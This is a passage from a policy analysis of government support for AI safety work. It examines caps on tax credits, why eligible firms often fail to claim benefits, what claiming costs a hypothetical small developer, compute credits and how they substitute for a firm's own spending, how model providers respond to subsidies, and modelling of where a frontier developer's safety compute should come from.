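Here η measures how productive the firm's research is, and θ, which is less than 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. The firm keeps spending until the gain from another dollar equals the dollar's cost after the credit, c, so it spends

x = (θη / c)^(1/(1−θ))

The exponent 1/(1−θ) is the elasticity. The cost c jumps at the limit, so firms that find the next dollar worthwhile at the lower cost but not at the higher one all stop exactly there.

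Under a 25 percent safety credit that covers only the first $1 million, a dollar of safety work costs 75 cents below the cap and a full dollar above it. At an elasticity of 1.25, any developer that would have spent between $1 million and about $1.43 million with an unlimited credit would spend exactly $1 million. Developers that would have spent more than that would go past the cap, but would spend only what they would have spent with no credit.

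The Canadian data do not fit the simplest version of this story. The number of firms unaffected by the reform jumped just above the limit, not below it. The model allows for this because each research dollar costs a firm more above the limit, so a small difference in productivity leads to a smaller difference in spending, and firms there are packed more closely together. This evidence comes from a small minority, since only about 2 percent of the yearly observations were above the limit. The average firm spent about $83,000 on research, against a limit of up to $2 million.

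A limit on who can claim distorts choices more than a cap on how much they can claim. If a safety credit were open only to firms with up to 49 staff, a developer with 49 staff and $1 million of safety spending would lose $250,000 by hiring one more person, whereas under a cap it would lose nothing. The UK scheme limited who could claim, but Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found only slight and statistically insignificant bunching of firms below the limit after the reform. The UK tested three measures of size, and a company changed category only after two consecutive years on the other side of the limit, so staying just under one threshold for one year achieved little.

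A limit on training compute would be easier to stay under than a limit on staff or sales, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance but cannot decide exactly how much its customers will buy. If a credit were available only below 10^25 operations, some developers would stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 to keep it, and might then improve the model in ways that a count of training operations would not include.

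## Who claims, and why many eligible firms do not

A cap or size limit determines which developers may claim a credit, but many firms never claim benefits they are eligible for. Take-up, the share of eligible firms that claim, depends on the firms themselves.

If forty developers like Minnow all claimed the credit, they would do about $12.1 million of new safety work for $10 million of credit. If only fifteen did, the government would pay $3.75 million for about $4.5 million of new work. Each dollar of credit would produce as much new work as before, but the credit would reach fewer developers. A firm can also claim the credit without doing any new safety work, as Minnow would if its accountant discovered the credit only while preparing last year's tax return.

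### A refund that most firms did not claim

The best evidence on take-up among companies comes from a US tax refund unrelated to research. Before Congress changed the rules in 2017, a company with a loss could usually set it against its profits from the previous two years and get back tax it had already paid, or keep the loss to reduce a later tax bill. At a 35 percent tax rate, a $100 loss was worth $35 if the company claimed the refund at once, but $30.60 if it waited two years to use the loss, assuming a 7 percent return.

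Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, examined 1.2 million corporate tax returns from 1998 to 2011 on which the company could have claimed a refund of at least $1,000. Companies claimed the refund in only 37 percent of cases and collected $187 billion of the $357 billion available.

Larger firms claimed more often, but even the largest often didn't claim.

| Firms, ranked by sales | Average sales | Average refund available | Share claimed |
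|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth | $340,000 | $4,900 | 31% |
| Sixth tenth | $2 million | $14,000 | 38% |
| Ninth tenth | $8.7 million | $65,000 | 44% |
| Top 0.1% | $29.6 billion | $143 million | 52% |

Zwick followed companies for ten years after a loss and found that in 79 percent of cases, the refund would have been worth more than keeping the loss for later years. Companies that kept their losses had used only about half of them after two years and three-quarters after six, because many failed or stayed unprofitable. The extra paperwork for a refund cost most small and medium-sized firms between $40 and $3,000, yet these firms passed up about half of the refunds worth more than $10,000.

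Many of the firms that did not claim the refund probably never made a choice. The tax return had a box for companies that wanted to give up the refund, and only 30 percent of the firms that did not claim had ticked it.

Almost all companies hire an outside tax preparer, so Zwick tested whether the preparer affected claims by comparing about 62,000 companies before and after they changed preparers. Moving from an unlicensed preparer to a certified public accountant raised the chance of a claim by 6.8 percentage points. Moving from a preparer with small clients to one with large clients raised it by 6.4 points.

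A company might change preparers because it has hired a better manager, who would have claimed the refund with either preparer. Zwick therefore looked separately at 4,912 cases in which the old preparer had died or moved at least 75 miles away. In these cases, the effect of the new preparer's skill was 94 percent as large as the main estimates predicted, so better managers probably do not explain the result. Preparers made no detectable difference among the largest tenth of firms, which can hire the best ones or do the work themselves.

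The data cannot show whether the weaker preparers didn't know about the refund, didn't bother with it or feared an audit. Zwick also studied only one tax rule and did not measure what companies lost in investment or jobs by not claiming the refund.

Minnow has far more reason to claim $250,000 than the typical company in the study had to claim its refund, since the median refund was about $5,700. But those companies only had to recalculate old tax returns, while Minnow would have to prove, to get a safety credit, that it did the work and that the work was safety work.

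### What stops a firm from claiming

Some firms do not know that a benefit exists. In 2010 Congress created a credit for small employers that pay for their staff's health insurance. GAO's *Small Employer Health Tax Credit* (2012) cites two 2011 surveys in which only about half of small businesses had heard of it. About 170,300 employers claimed it for 2010, of an estimated 1.4 million to 4 million that were eligible, so take-up was between about 4 and 12 percent. Lack of awareness explains only part of this, because if half of the eligible employers knew about the credit, at most about a quarter of those that knew claimed it.

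The work of claiming deterred other employers. An employer had to convert its workers' hours into full-time equivalents, work out their average wage and compare its premiums with a state average. The claim took 15 calculations, 11 of them based on separate worksheets, although the IRS advertised "3 Simple Steps" for checking eligibility. Tax preparers told GAO that clients spent two to eight hours gathering the information, and that the calculation then took the preparers three to five hours. At the $122 an hour that preparers charged in a 2008 survey, the calculation alone cost $366 to $610.

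The average credit was $2,700, so claiming was usually worthwhile for those who did it. But 83 percent of claimants could not get the full rate, and many employers that did not claim would probably have received less than the average. Tax preparers said that owners did not want to spend time or money on a claim that would probably bring in little.

The credit was also too small to make employers start offering health insurance, according to their representatives. By one estimate, 83 percent of the employers that otherwise qualified for the full rate did not offer it, so they had no premiums to claim for. Some of what looks like low take-up was therefore the credit failing to get employers to offer insurance. A safety credit would have the same problem with developers that do no safety work.

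A larger benefit does not necessarily raise take-up much. The health credit's top rate for small businesses rose from 35 to 50 percent of premiums in 2014. About 181,000 employers claimed it that year, slightly fewer than in 2010 by a revised count, according to GAO's *Small Employer Health Tax Credit* (2016). The comparison is imperfect because from 2014 employers could claim for only two consecutive years. Zwick found a similar pattern during recessions, when Congress let firms claim loss refunds against five years of past profits instead of two. The refunds available grew by 40 to 50 percent, but overall take-up was slightly lower than in other years.

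Fear of an audit is harder to measure. When a company claimed the loss refund, the IRS reviewed its earlier tax returns. By law the IRS could not use that review to demand more than the refund, but Zwick thinks the perceived risk may still have deterred claims. Statements by some large public companies suggest the work of dealing with an audit outweighed the benefit of getting the money early. For a safety credit, the fear would be more reasonable, because nobody has yet settled what counts as safety work.

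Claiming the loss refund was the faster way to get the money, so delay cannot explain its low take-up. Delay does make other benefits less attractive. In earlier research that Zwick cites, he and James Mahon found that firms responded to investment tax breaks only when the breaks brought in cash immediately.

Firms can also lose out by missing a deadline. A young company that wants to use the research credit against its payroll taxes must choose that option by the due date of its original income tax return, including extensions, according to the IRS. If its accountant learns about the option a year later, the company can only carry the missed year's credit forward, to use if it makes a profit.

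### When Minnow's claim stops paying

To claim the Americans for Responsible Innovation credit, Minnow would have to write the public risk document, or safety framework, and publish its findings. Some of the costs of claiming don't depend on how much Minnow spends on safety, so they matter most for small claims.

These invented costs show how the calculation works. Minnow pays an adviser $20,000 a year to prepare the claim. An engineer who costs $250,000 a year spends a tenth of the year recording which work was for safety, at a cost of $25,000. The framework costs $75,000 to write in the first year and $20,000 a year to update after that. Preparing findings for publication costs $30,000 a year. The total is $150,000 in the first year and $95,000 in each later year.

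At a 25 percent rate, Minnow needs $600,000 of safety spending to earn back the first year's $150,000. It also has to allow for the wait and for the chance of an audit. The spending level at which a claim breaks even is

S = (F + πA) / (c × v × (1 − πk))

where F is the fixed cost, c is the credit rate, v is the present value of a dollar of credit, π is the chance of an audit, A is the cost of defending the claim and k is the share of the credit that an audit takes away. A refund that arrives after 18 months makes v about 0.81, because Minnow's investors expect 15 percent a year. Suppose the tax agency audits one claim in five, each audit uses up $62,500 of an engineer's time, and an audited firm loses a quarter of its credit on average.

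| Costs included | Break-even spending, first year | Break-even spending, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs only | $600,000 | $380,000 |
| Fixed costs and the wait | $740,000 | $469,000 |
| Fixed costs, the wait and audits | $844,000 | $558,000 |

Minnow's $1 million of safety spending is just above the first-year threshold. After costs, Minnow gains about $30,000 that year, or 3 cents per dollar of safety spending instead of 25. In later years it gains about $85,000. If Minnow's hospital customers would have demanded a safety framework anyway, the claim is worth more, because only the extra work counts as a cost.

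Even if Matrix spent ten times as much as Minnow to prepare its claim, the $1.5 million would be only 15 percent of Matrix's $10 million credit.

Developers that claim the credit earn the full 25 cents on each extra dollar of safety work, so fixed costs don't weaken their incentive. But a developer that spends $400,000 on safety would have to more than double its budget before a first claim paid off, so the credit gives it almost no reason to spend a little more.

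A cap on qualifying spending makes this problem worse. Paying only on the first $1 million would limit what frontier developers can collect, but at these claim costs a first claim would be worthwhile only for developers that spend at least $844,000, and none could gain more than $30,000 from it. A government that wants a low cap therefore also needs to lower the cost of claiming.

The evidence on compliance costs comes mostly from larger firms. McBride, in *Results of a Survey Measuring Business Tax Compliance Costs*, surveyed 21 multinational companies averaging about 148,000 employees each. Income tax staff made up about 0.05 percent of employees across the group and about 0.5 percent at the five smallest companies. The sample is small, and all of the companies were far larger than Minnow. Even at 0.5 percent, Minnow would have an eighth of one person for all its tax work.

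### Who gets the US research credit

Large companies receive most of the federal research credit. In 2005, 549 corporations with receipts of at least $1 billion claimed more than half of the $6 billion total, according to GAO. The IRS's *The Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2008) reports that firms with receipts between $2.5 million and $10 million claimed about $193 million that year, compared with about $5 billion for those with $250 million or more.

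In 2013, the latest year with published figures, corporations with at least $250 million in receipts made 14 percent of the claims for the federal research credit and received 85 percent of the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). Their average claim was about 35 times as large as that of smaller corporations.

None of these figures measure take-up. Large companies also do most of the research, so small firms could claim everything they were due and still receive a tiny share of the total. The 19-country study of research tax relief comes closer to measuring take-up, and it found that fewer than half of the firms doing research in the average group received any relief. The US figures show that small firms made most of the claims, but not how many eligible small firms did not claim.

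In Zwick's data, firms that claimed other tax credits were consistently more likely to claim the loss refund. If the same is true of a safety credit, developers that already claim the research credit would be the first to use it, because they have an adviser and a system for recording staff time.

### What helps firms to claim

Emailing firms about a scheme can help when claiming is easy. In spring 2020, Custódio, Hansman and Mendes ran a randomised trial with more than 100,000 Portuguese firms, described in *Information Frictions and Firm Take-Up of Government Support* (2024). Some firms received emails explaining the benefits and eligibility rules of one of two pandemic schemes, with a link to the official site. One scheme helped firms pay workers they had temporarily sent home. Firms applied for it through a social security website they already used, the system automatically accepted those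 that qualified, and support began the next day.

In the control group, about 32 percent of firms said they had applied for this scheme. The emails raised that share by 2 to 4 percentage points, and firms that received them were 1 percentage point more likely to survive for at least two years. The effect was mostly among smaller firms and those outside the cities.

Emails about the other scheme, which offered government-backed loans, had no effect. Custódio and colleagues prefer the explanation that banks profited from the loans and had already told their customers about them. The scheme may instead have been too complicated for information to help, since firms had to arrange the loans with a bank and the rules varied by industry. The researchers also sent some firms step-by-step instructions for applying, which made no difference beyond the basic information.

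The IRS had less success with publicity for the health credit. It tried to inform 4.4 million taxpayers who might qualify, but only about 228,000 had claimed it by mid-May 2011, according to TIGTA. This figure is higher than GAO's because business partners can each claim a share of one firm's credit. IRS staff also discussed the credit at more than 1,500 events. GAO concluded that more publicity was unlikely to help much, because the credit was small and the rules excluded most employers from the full amount.

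Simpler rules might help more. GAO suggested that the government could count employees, a figure already on employers' tax returns, instead of calculating full-time equivalents, or pay a flat amount per employee. Either change would target the money less precisely. There is some indirect evidence from the research credit that companies prefer simpler rules. In 2014 they claimed $7.8 billion through its simplified method, 73 percent more than through the regular one. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the simplified method probably also pays many companies more.

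A shorter form does not remove the work of documenting a claim. From the 2026 tax year, companies claiming the research credit have to break their spending down by product or process. Companies using the payroll offset are exempt, as are those with up to $1.5 million of research spending and average receipts of up to $50 million, so Minnow would be exempt. But Plante Moran (2024), an accountancy firm, warns that exempt companies must still keep supporting documents for every product or process in the claim. In the calculation above, the exemption might save Minnow some of the adviser's fee but little of the engineer's time.

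Advance approval would reduce firms' fear of an audit, but they have to apply for it, and few in the UK have. Paying firms through an account they already use removes a different obstacle, and the Portuguese wage scheme shows how well this can work. The American payroll offset does this only in part, because a company still has to calculate its research credit on one form, choose the offset on its income tax return, and attach a second form to its employment tax return. A government could also pay a safety credit as a discount on a developer's cloud computing bill, but someone would still have to decide which computing was for safety.

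Personal help seems to work better than written help. *Take-up of Social Benefits*, by Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, reports two national experiments with job seekers in France. A meeting with social services to check eligibility and help with applications raised the number of people who took up new benefits by 29 percent. An online tool that told people what they were entitled to had no effect. The experiments involved individuals, not companies, but the result fits the failure of the written instructions in Portugal and the effect of skilled preparers in the United States.

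The people who would have gained most from the French meetings were the least likely to attend. A free adviser for small developers would therefore probably have to contact them instead of waiting for them to book an appointment. Zwick suggests training tax preparers or having the tax agency calculate each firm's refund automatically. Automatic calculation would not work for a safety credit, because no tax agency knows how much a developer spends on safety.

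### The case for keeping claims difficult

In Portugal, the emails mostly brought in smaller firms and others that probably had more to gain from the scheme. In Zwick's study, whether a firm claimed depended partly on its accountant's skill, which is a poor guide to its need for the money. Both findings seem to count against the argument, made by some economists, that a difficult application can be useful because it discourages firms that have little need for the money or no real research to show.

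A stronger argument is that short forms leave officials with too little to check. TIGTA found that the health credit form lacked some of the data and calculations needed to verify a claim, even though employers thought it was too complicated. A form can therefore burden claimants and still let wrong claims through.

Advisers who take a share of the payment find more claims, but some of those claims will be wrong. When claims are also easy to make, the result can be losses to error and fraud like the UK's. In the United States, according to Zwick, federal rules generally barred tax preparers from taking a share of a client's refund, so they charged by the hour or by the form. A preparer who overlooked a $10,000 refund lost nothing, which may be one reason so few firms claimed.

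The Portuguese banks had better incentives. They earned money from each loan, which gave them a reason to find eligible firms, but they could lose up to a fifth of a loan to a bad borrower because the government guaranteed as little as 80 percent of it. A safety credit could copy this by letting advisers take a commission but making them repay it, and perhaps part of the credit, if an audit rejects the claim. Advisers would then have a reason to look for small developers and turn away weak claims, although they might also avoid honest developers whose work is hard to classify.

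A government can also simplify claims by paying only for things that are easy to verify. If it paid a fixed $25,000 toward an outside test of a model, a firm would need to submit little more than the tester's invoice and report. Minnow would not have to divide its engineers' hours between safety and product work, but it would get nothing for the safety work its own staff do.

### The two AI proposals

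Frontier developers would have little trouble claiming the Americans for Responsible Innovation credit. They have tax departments, and by 2026 three states had passed laws on safety frameworks, according to the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, so these developers can meet one of the credit's main conditions by obeying the law.

The California and New York laws don't require Minnow to write a framework, so it would have to write one just to claim the credit. Some of the required contents would also make little sense for Minnow, which adapts models that other companies trained. For example, Haykel would have each framework state what the developer will do if its models cross dangerous capability thresholds.

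Exempting developers like Minnow from the framework would halve Minnow's first-year costs to $75,000 and lower the break-even point from $844,000 to about $454,000. That would probably help small developers more than an email campaign, because many of them would be right not to claim under the original rules.

The credit's ten-year life helps because a developer could spread the cost of its first claim over many years. But a developer can claim only in years when its spending exceeds the previous year's, which makes this harder. If Minnow's budget rises only every other year, it can claim only every other year, while still paying for updates to its framework in between.

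The research credit in Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft would probably be no easier to claim. A summary of the draft describes a requirement for detailed safety documentation, meant to separate real safety work from work that only looks like it. The plan also has a recapture rule that would take back credits from unsafe developers, a risk that a firm can avoid by never claiming. If Minnow thought it had a one in ten chance of losing its whole credit this way, its first-year break-even point would rise from $844,000 to about $938,000.

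Their credit for buyers of certified AI has a different weakness, which is that it relies on thousands of customers to claim small amounts. A clinic that spends $20,000 a year on a certified chatbot would get $2,000 at a 10 percent rate, less than the average health insurance credit that most small employers never claimed. If few customers claim, certification brings a developer little extra business. The government could avoid this by having the seller take 10 percent off the bill and claim the money back for all its customers at once. Buyers would then have nothing to file, but Minnow, as a seller, would have one more claim to prepare.

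## Compute credits and other help in kind

A government can also give developers what they need for safety work instead of money to buy it. The most discussed form is a compute credit, which provides free or discounted computing power. Minnow can use a compute credit even if it owes no tax, and the credit arrives before the work starts, unlike a tax refund.

Computing power is also easier to control than cash. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large-scale computing is hard to hide, that the owner of the chips can shut a user out, and that usage can be measured. The operator of a public supercomputer can therefore give Minnow a fixed number of chip-hours, accept only jobs that an official has approved, and end its access if it runs anything else. With a cash grant, officials would have to check invoices and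 timesheets afterwards.

As with a tax credit, someone still has to judge which computing jobs count as safety work. The government also can't tell from metering its own chips what Minnow does with Minnow's chips.

### The computing budget that a credit frees

Suppose Minnow's $1 million of safety spending consists of $700,000 in salaries and $300,000 in rented computing. The government gives it $500,000 worth of computing that it may use only for safety. Minnow moves its existing safety jobs to the government's chips and spends its own $300,000 on training its product. An inspector would find nothing wrong, because every job on the government's chips is real safety work. But Minnow's safety computing has risen by only $200,000, or 40 cents per dollar of credit, while its spending on product training has risen by $300,000.

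The size of the credit matters. Let C be what Minnow already spends on safety computing, G the credit, and m the share of an extra dollar of cash that Minnow would put into safety computing. If it uses the whole credit, its safety computing becomes

max(G, C + mG)

The second term is what Minnow would choose if it received the same amount in cash. The restriction to safety changes Minnow's behavior only when G is larger than C / (1 − m). With m at 10 percent, this threshold is about $333,000.

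| Credit | Safety computing if paid in cash | Safety computing with a restricted credit | New safety computing per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $325,000 | $325,000 | $0.10 |
| $500,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 | $0.40 |
| $1 million | $400,000 | $1 million | $0.70 |

Large credits look better in the table because they exceed the spending Minnow could shift to other uses, but Minnow also needs people to run the jobs. Its $700,000 pays for fewer than three safety engineers at $250,000 each, and each engineer uses about $107,000 of computing. At that ratio, another $200,000 of computing would require nearly two more engineers and $467,000 in salaries. If Minnow has put its spare $300,000 into the product, it can't hire them, and part of the credit will probably expire or go toward larger versions of tests it already runs.

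The restriction would hardly affect Matrix. If it already spends $20 million a year on safety computing, a $10 million credit replaces half of that and frees $10 million worth of its own chips for capability research. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" in the registration document for its share sale. Since cheaper computing power can make competing developers less safe, a safety-only credit for Matrix might do harm even if Matrix followed every rule.

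This kind of substitution also happens outside AI. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Malawi in which subsidized fertilizer partly displaced fertilizer that farmers would have bought themselves.

A government could require Minnow to keep up the safety computing it pays for itself while it receives the credit. Officials would then need Minnow's own cloud bills as well as the government's logs, and the requirement would have the same problem with uneven budgets as any rule based on last year's spending.

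Another remedy is to discount every hour instead of giving a fixed amount. At half price, Minnow would pay less for each hour of safety computing, including hours beyond its current budget. If Minnow responded with the elasticity of 1.25 that Appelt and colleagues found for research at similar firms, its safety computing would rise from $300,000 to about $713,000. The government would pay $357,000 and get $413,000 of new work, or $1.16 of new work per dollar. That elasticity is for research as a whole, most of which is salaries, so it may be wrong for computing. The discount would also tempt Minnow to label product runs as safety work, a problem that a fixed credit limits because it runs out.

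### Who gets public computing power

Most public computing programs serve researchers, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US. Some governments run their own machines, while others, such as India's, hand out vouchers for commercial cloud services. Davies and Vipra think publicly owned AI machines suit safety research, and warn that vouchers may simply subsidize the companies that already dominate the market.

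The main US program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. Federal laboratories and private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, supply the computing power. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but the foundation is making it a lasting program. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, that will provide coordination, a national portal, training and user support. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish the resource in law.

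Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. The amounts of computing power are small. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculated that the whole resource equalled roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would be between five and six per team if 900 teams shared them evenly. Minnow's hypothetical $500,000 would rent about 28 chips for a full year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

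Safety has moved down NAIRR's list of priorities. The NAIRR Pilot's opening call gave preference to work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as testing models, making them easier to interpret and protecting them against attack. In a later call, which opened in May 2024, AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together were one of 13 focus areas, alongside cancer treatment and farm infrastructure. That call, as described in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, reserves no computing power for safety. NSF's total doesn't count safety projects separately, but the pilot promised to publish every project's title and abstract, so an outsider could count them.

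Applying is much easier than claiming a tax credit. The opening call asked for a description of no more than three pages, and reviewers decide each month on the requests that arrive by the 15th. But start-ups and small businesses, including Minnow, could apply only if they already held a federal grant, such as one of the Department of Energy awards that Howell studied. Applicants in the opening call also had to publish their results, and a team that expected to produce commercial intellectual property had to make its own arrangements with whoever supplied the chips. A company testing a chatbot on one hospital's records would struggle with both rules.

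California's planned public cloud, CalCompute, has a closer link to safety on paper. The Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the bill that provides for CalCompute, describes it as a computing cluster "to support AI research and safety testing". The law itself gives CalCompute a wider purpose, the development of AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable.

CalCompute doesn't yet exist. By law, a consortium must send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027 that covers the cost, possible funding sources and recommended rules for use. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project, says the cloud can start only after legislators fund it. The consortium is preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Nobody has published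 the rules that will determine whether a firm like Minnow gets access or whether any hours are set aside for safety tests.

European programs have fewer barriers for companies. EuroHPC, a network of supercomputers that EU countries share, is free to use, including for companies that commit to publishing their findings. Its budget is about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. The EU has since added "AI Factories", computing centers meant to help start-ups and industry as well as scientists. Nagar and Eaves say these centers focus on health and manufacturing, and mention no share for safety. In the UK, the government announced in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, would have priority access to the national AI Research Resource. That priority is for the state's own safety researchers, not for developers.

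Beijing and Shenzhen pay firms directly. Beijing sets aside 100 million yuan a year for firms that provide large-model services and covers up to 30 percent of their computing costs. Shenzhen sets aside 500 million yuan a year and covers up to 50 percent. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), the source of these figures, mentions no safety condition in either city. At the maximum rates, Beijing's money would support about 333 million yuan of computing a year and Shenzhen's 1 billion yuan. Both cities use the discount form that would work better for Minnow, but they apply it to all computing, so it cuts the cost of product training as much as that of safety tests.

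### Credits from companies, and credits for outside researchers

Start-ups can also get free computing from the companies that sell it. Google, for example, has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 of cloud credits over two years. The companies do this to win customers. A start-up that builds its product on one company's systems learns how they behave and where they fail, and it would lose much of that knowledge by switching to another company's.

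Xu and colleagues model this incentive. A model provider may charge a low fee at first and earn the money back later, because the customer's growing experience makes it cheaper to stay than to leave. A commercial credit is an extreme version of the low fee. It doesn't require safety work, though Minnow can use it for some.

Commercial credits weaken the case for public ones. If Minnow can already train its product on Google's credits, it can spend its own cash on safety computing, and a government that adds $500,000 may be paying for tests that Minnow could have afforded. Officials could ask applicants to declare their commercial credits, which most start-ups could easily list.

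Other programs give computing power to independent safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, begun in 2025, offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to cloud computing for alignment research. A university group usually has no budget for training products, so there is little risk that it will divert the support to that purpose. The published results are open to every developer, including small ones that could never run the experiments. However, the project does nothing to make Matrix or Minnow test its own product more carefully, and academics often cannot study a frontier developer's unreleased models.

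### When the provider changes its prices

Minnow adapts another company's model, and that company sets the prices for adapting the model and for using it afterward. It can change either price when a subsidy arrives.

Qian and colleagues model one provider and two firms that compete for the same consumers. Each firm prepares data, pays the provider to train the model further on it (fine-tuning), and pays again each time a customer uses the result. When the government covers a share of the provider's computing cost for fine-tuning, the provider lowers its fine-tuning price, the firms use more data, their products improve and consumers gain.

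The provider always profits from the subsidy, but the firms may not. They spend more on preparing data, and because better products attract more use, the provider can raise its price for that use. Qian and colleagues find that the firms' profits fall when fine-tuning takes a lot of computing.

Solving the paper's equations with invented numbers shows how the provider and the firms share the subsidy. Suppose a fine-tuning job on V units of data costs the provider 4V² in computing and the firm 0.7V² in preparation. The parameters for price competition and quality competition between the firms are both 1. If the government pays half the computing cost, Shenzhen's top rate, the provider cuts its fine-tuning price by 15 percent and the firms use 72 percent more data. The price for using the model rises by only 0.3 percent.

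| Group | Change per dollar of subsidy |
|---|---|
| Consumers | +$0.46 |
| Model provider | +$0.58 |
| The two firms together | −$0.07 |

Both firms are worse off, mainly because each has to match the other's better product. Together the three groups gain 97 cents for every dollar the government spends.

Qian and colleagues consider a subsidy worthwhile only if consumers gain more than it costs, and this one fails that test. They find that subsidies pass when computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high. In one passage comparing policies they advise the opposite, but that contradicts their formal result. As chips get cheaper, a subsidy that fails today could start to pass. Their model covers general product quality, so it shows who would keep the money but not whether the product would be safer.

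Xu and colleagues find that a subsidy paid to the firm using a model, for each unit of use, can leave that firm worse off. In their numerical illustration, the firm earns 5 per unit of use, and the provider charges either 0.80 or 2.50. Without a subsidy, the provider may choose the low fee to build up the firm's experience and keep it as a customer. A subsidy of 0.50 raises the firm's usage, which increases the immediate profit from the high fee. If the provider switches to that fee, the firm pays 2.00 per unit after the subsidy instead of 0.80, and keeps 3.00 instead of 4.20. The provider also releases less of the information and tools that make its model easy to adapt, and the firm puts less work into adapting it. Total welfare falls even before counting the public money.

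This happens only when the firm's experience is just valuable enough to make the low fee worthwhile without a subsidy. In other cases, a small subsidy can benefit the provider, its rival, the firm and consumers. The size of the jump is also partly due to the model, which allows only two fees, while a real provider could raise its price by a few percent. Still, Xu and colleagues cite a housing study in which a general increase in the value of rent vouchers raised rents and did little to improve the quality of the homes.

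A credit set in dollars is the most exposed to price increases. If the provider's price rises from $2 to $2.50 per chip-hour, Minnow's $500,000 buys 200,000 hours instead of 250,000. A credit set in hours would protect Minnow, but the government would pay the increase unless it had fixed the price in advance. Time on a publicly owned machine avoids the problem, but only for work that can run there. Minnow cannot copy a provider's secret model weights onto a public supercomputer, so it would have to adapt an openly published model.

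Xu and colleagues suggest considering conditions on both price and openness, because a provider that can't raise its fee can still make its model harder to adapt. They have not tested whether such conditions would work.

### Where a large developer's safety compute could come from

Frontier developers cannot always buy more computing power, because they already use all they can get. When they can't, extra chips for safety have to come from another use. In a paper on allocation, Gan asks whether those chips should come from serving customers or from capability research.

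It starts from the same scenario as Gan's race model, in which customers get 45 percent of computing power, but has one developer and a regulator. Over 18 months, the developer's systems go from automating programming to outdoing top experts. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe without reducing the service customers would have received in those months by more than 11.5 percent or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year.

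Taking the chips from customers keeps capability progress on schedule but gives customers less service now. Taking them from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage but also keeps the developer at each stage longer. On Gan's numbers, the extra time matters more, so a chip taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a chip taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that will become available when capability research ends.

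The loss from that wait depends on how many of the released chips can serve customers. If customers could use all of them, taking chips from customers today removes about a third more danger per unit of lost service than taking them from research. If they could use none, taking chips from research is better by about the same margin. The better choice switches when customers could use 63.5 percent of all computing power after the race, compared with 45 percent during it.

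If research takes more than 64 percent of a developer's computing power, the chips should come from research, however much customers could use later, because taking one percentage point from a large research budget causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers received at most 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. This suggests that the chips should come from research, but the remainder also includes free users, internal use and safety work, so the true research share may be below 64 percent. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025.

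The answer also depends on how quickly customers' losses grow as their share shrinks, which Gan assumed rather than measured. If the allowance for lost service rises above about 30 percent, research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every released chip.

When the chips are spent on safety matters more than who supplies them, at least with the smaller allowance. Raising safety's share to a steady 14.8 percent by taking chips from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Giving safety more than a third of all computing at the start, then cutting that to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss of service. Early safety research protects every later stage, and customers lose less at the start because chips are scarcer and models weaker. Allowing chips to be taken from non-safety research as well lowers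 the chance of catastrophe by less than one further point.

Gan assumes that a regulator can see and enforce the split, and represents a rival only as a one-year limit on delay. Safety research that also speeds up capability causes the most trouble because it changes the tradeoffs between choices. A regulator that commits to a fixed split without knowing about this effect can land several percentage points from the best result.

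A public credit could in principle supply the chips for more safety work, so that a developer wouldn't have to take them from customers or research, but the amount needed makes that unlikely. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent at a company that spends as much on computing as Anthropic would cost almost $1 billion a quarter, while Shenzhen's subsidy is about $70 million a year. The developer could also move its own safety chips to research as soon as the public ones arrived. To prevent this, the regulator would have to fix how the developer divides its chips, and if it could do that, it wouldn't need the credit.

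Gan's result on timing is more useful for compute credits to smaller developers and outside researchers. A government can provide computing power in January, when a team plans its experiments, whereas a tax credit pays out only after the team has spent the money. The government could also put most of a multi-year allocation into the first year.

### Testing, sandboxes and shared tools

A public body could test Minnow's model itself instead of giving Minnow chips to do it. Nobody would have to decide which of Minnow's engineers were working on safety, and Minnow would need no extra staff to use the help. If Minnow would otherwise have paid $50,000 for an outside test, the free one frees up $50,000 for the product, as a compute credit does. If it would have skipped the test, all the work is new. Small developers probably skip more tests than large ones, so a larger share of the free testing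 they receive should be new work.

Governments currently concentrate on frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test those developers' models, sometimes before release. That makes sense if those models could do the most damage, and it gives Minnow indirect protection when it adapts one of them. But testing the original model won't show how a hospital chatbot that Minnow builds from it answers a frightened patient. Somebody would have to write a test for that with the hospital, and a national institute couldn't do so for every small firm.

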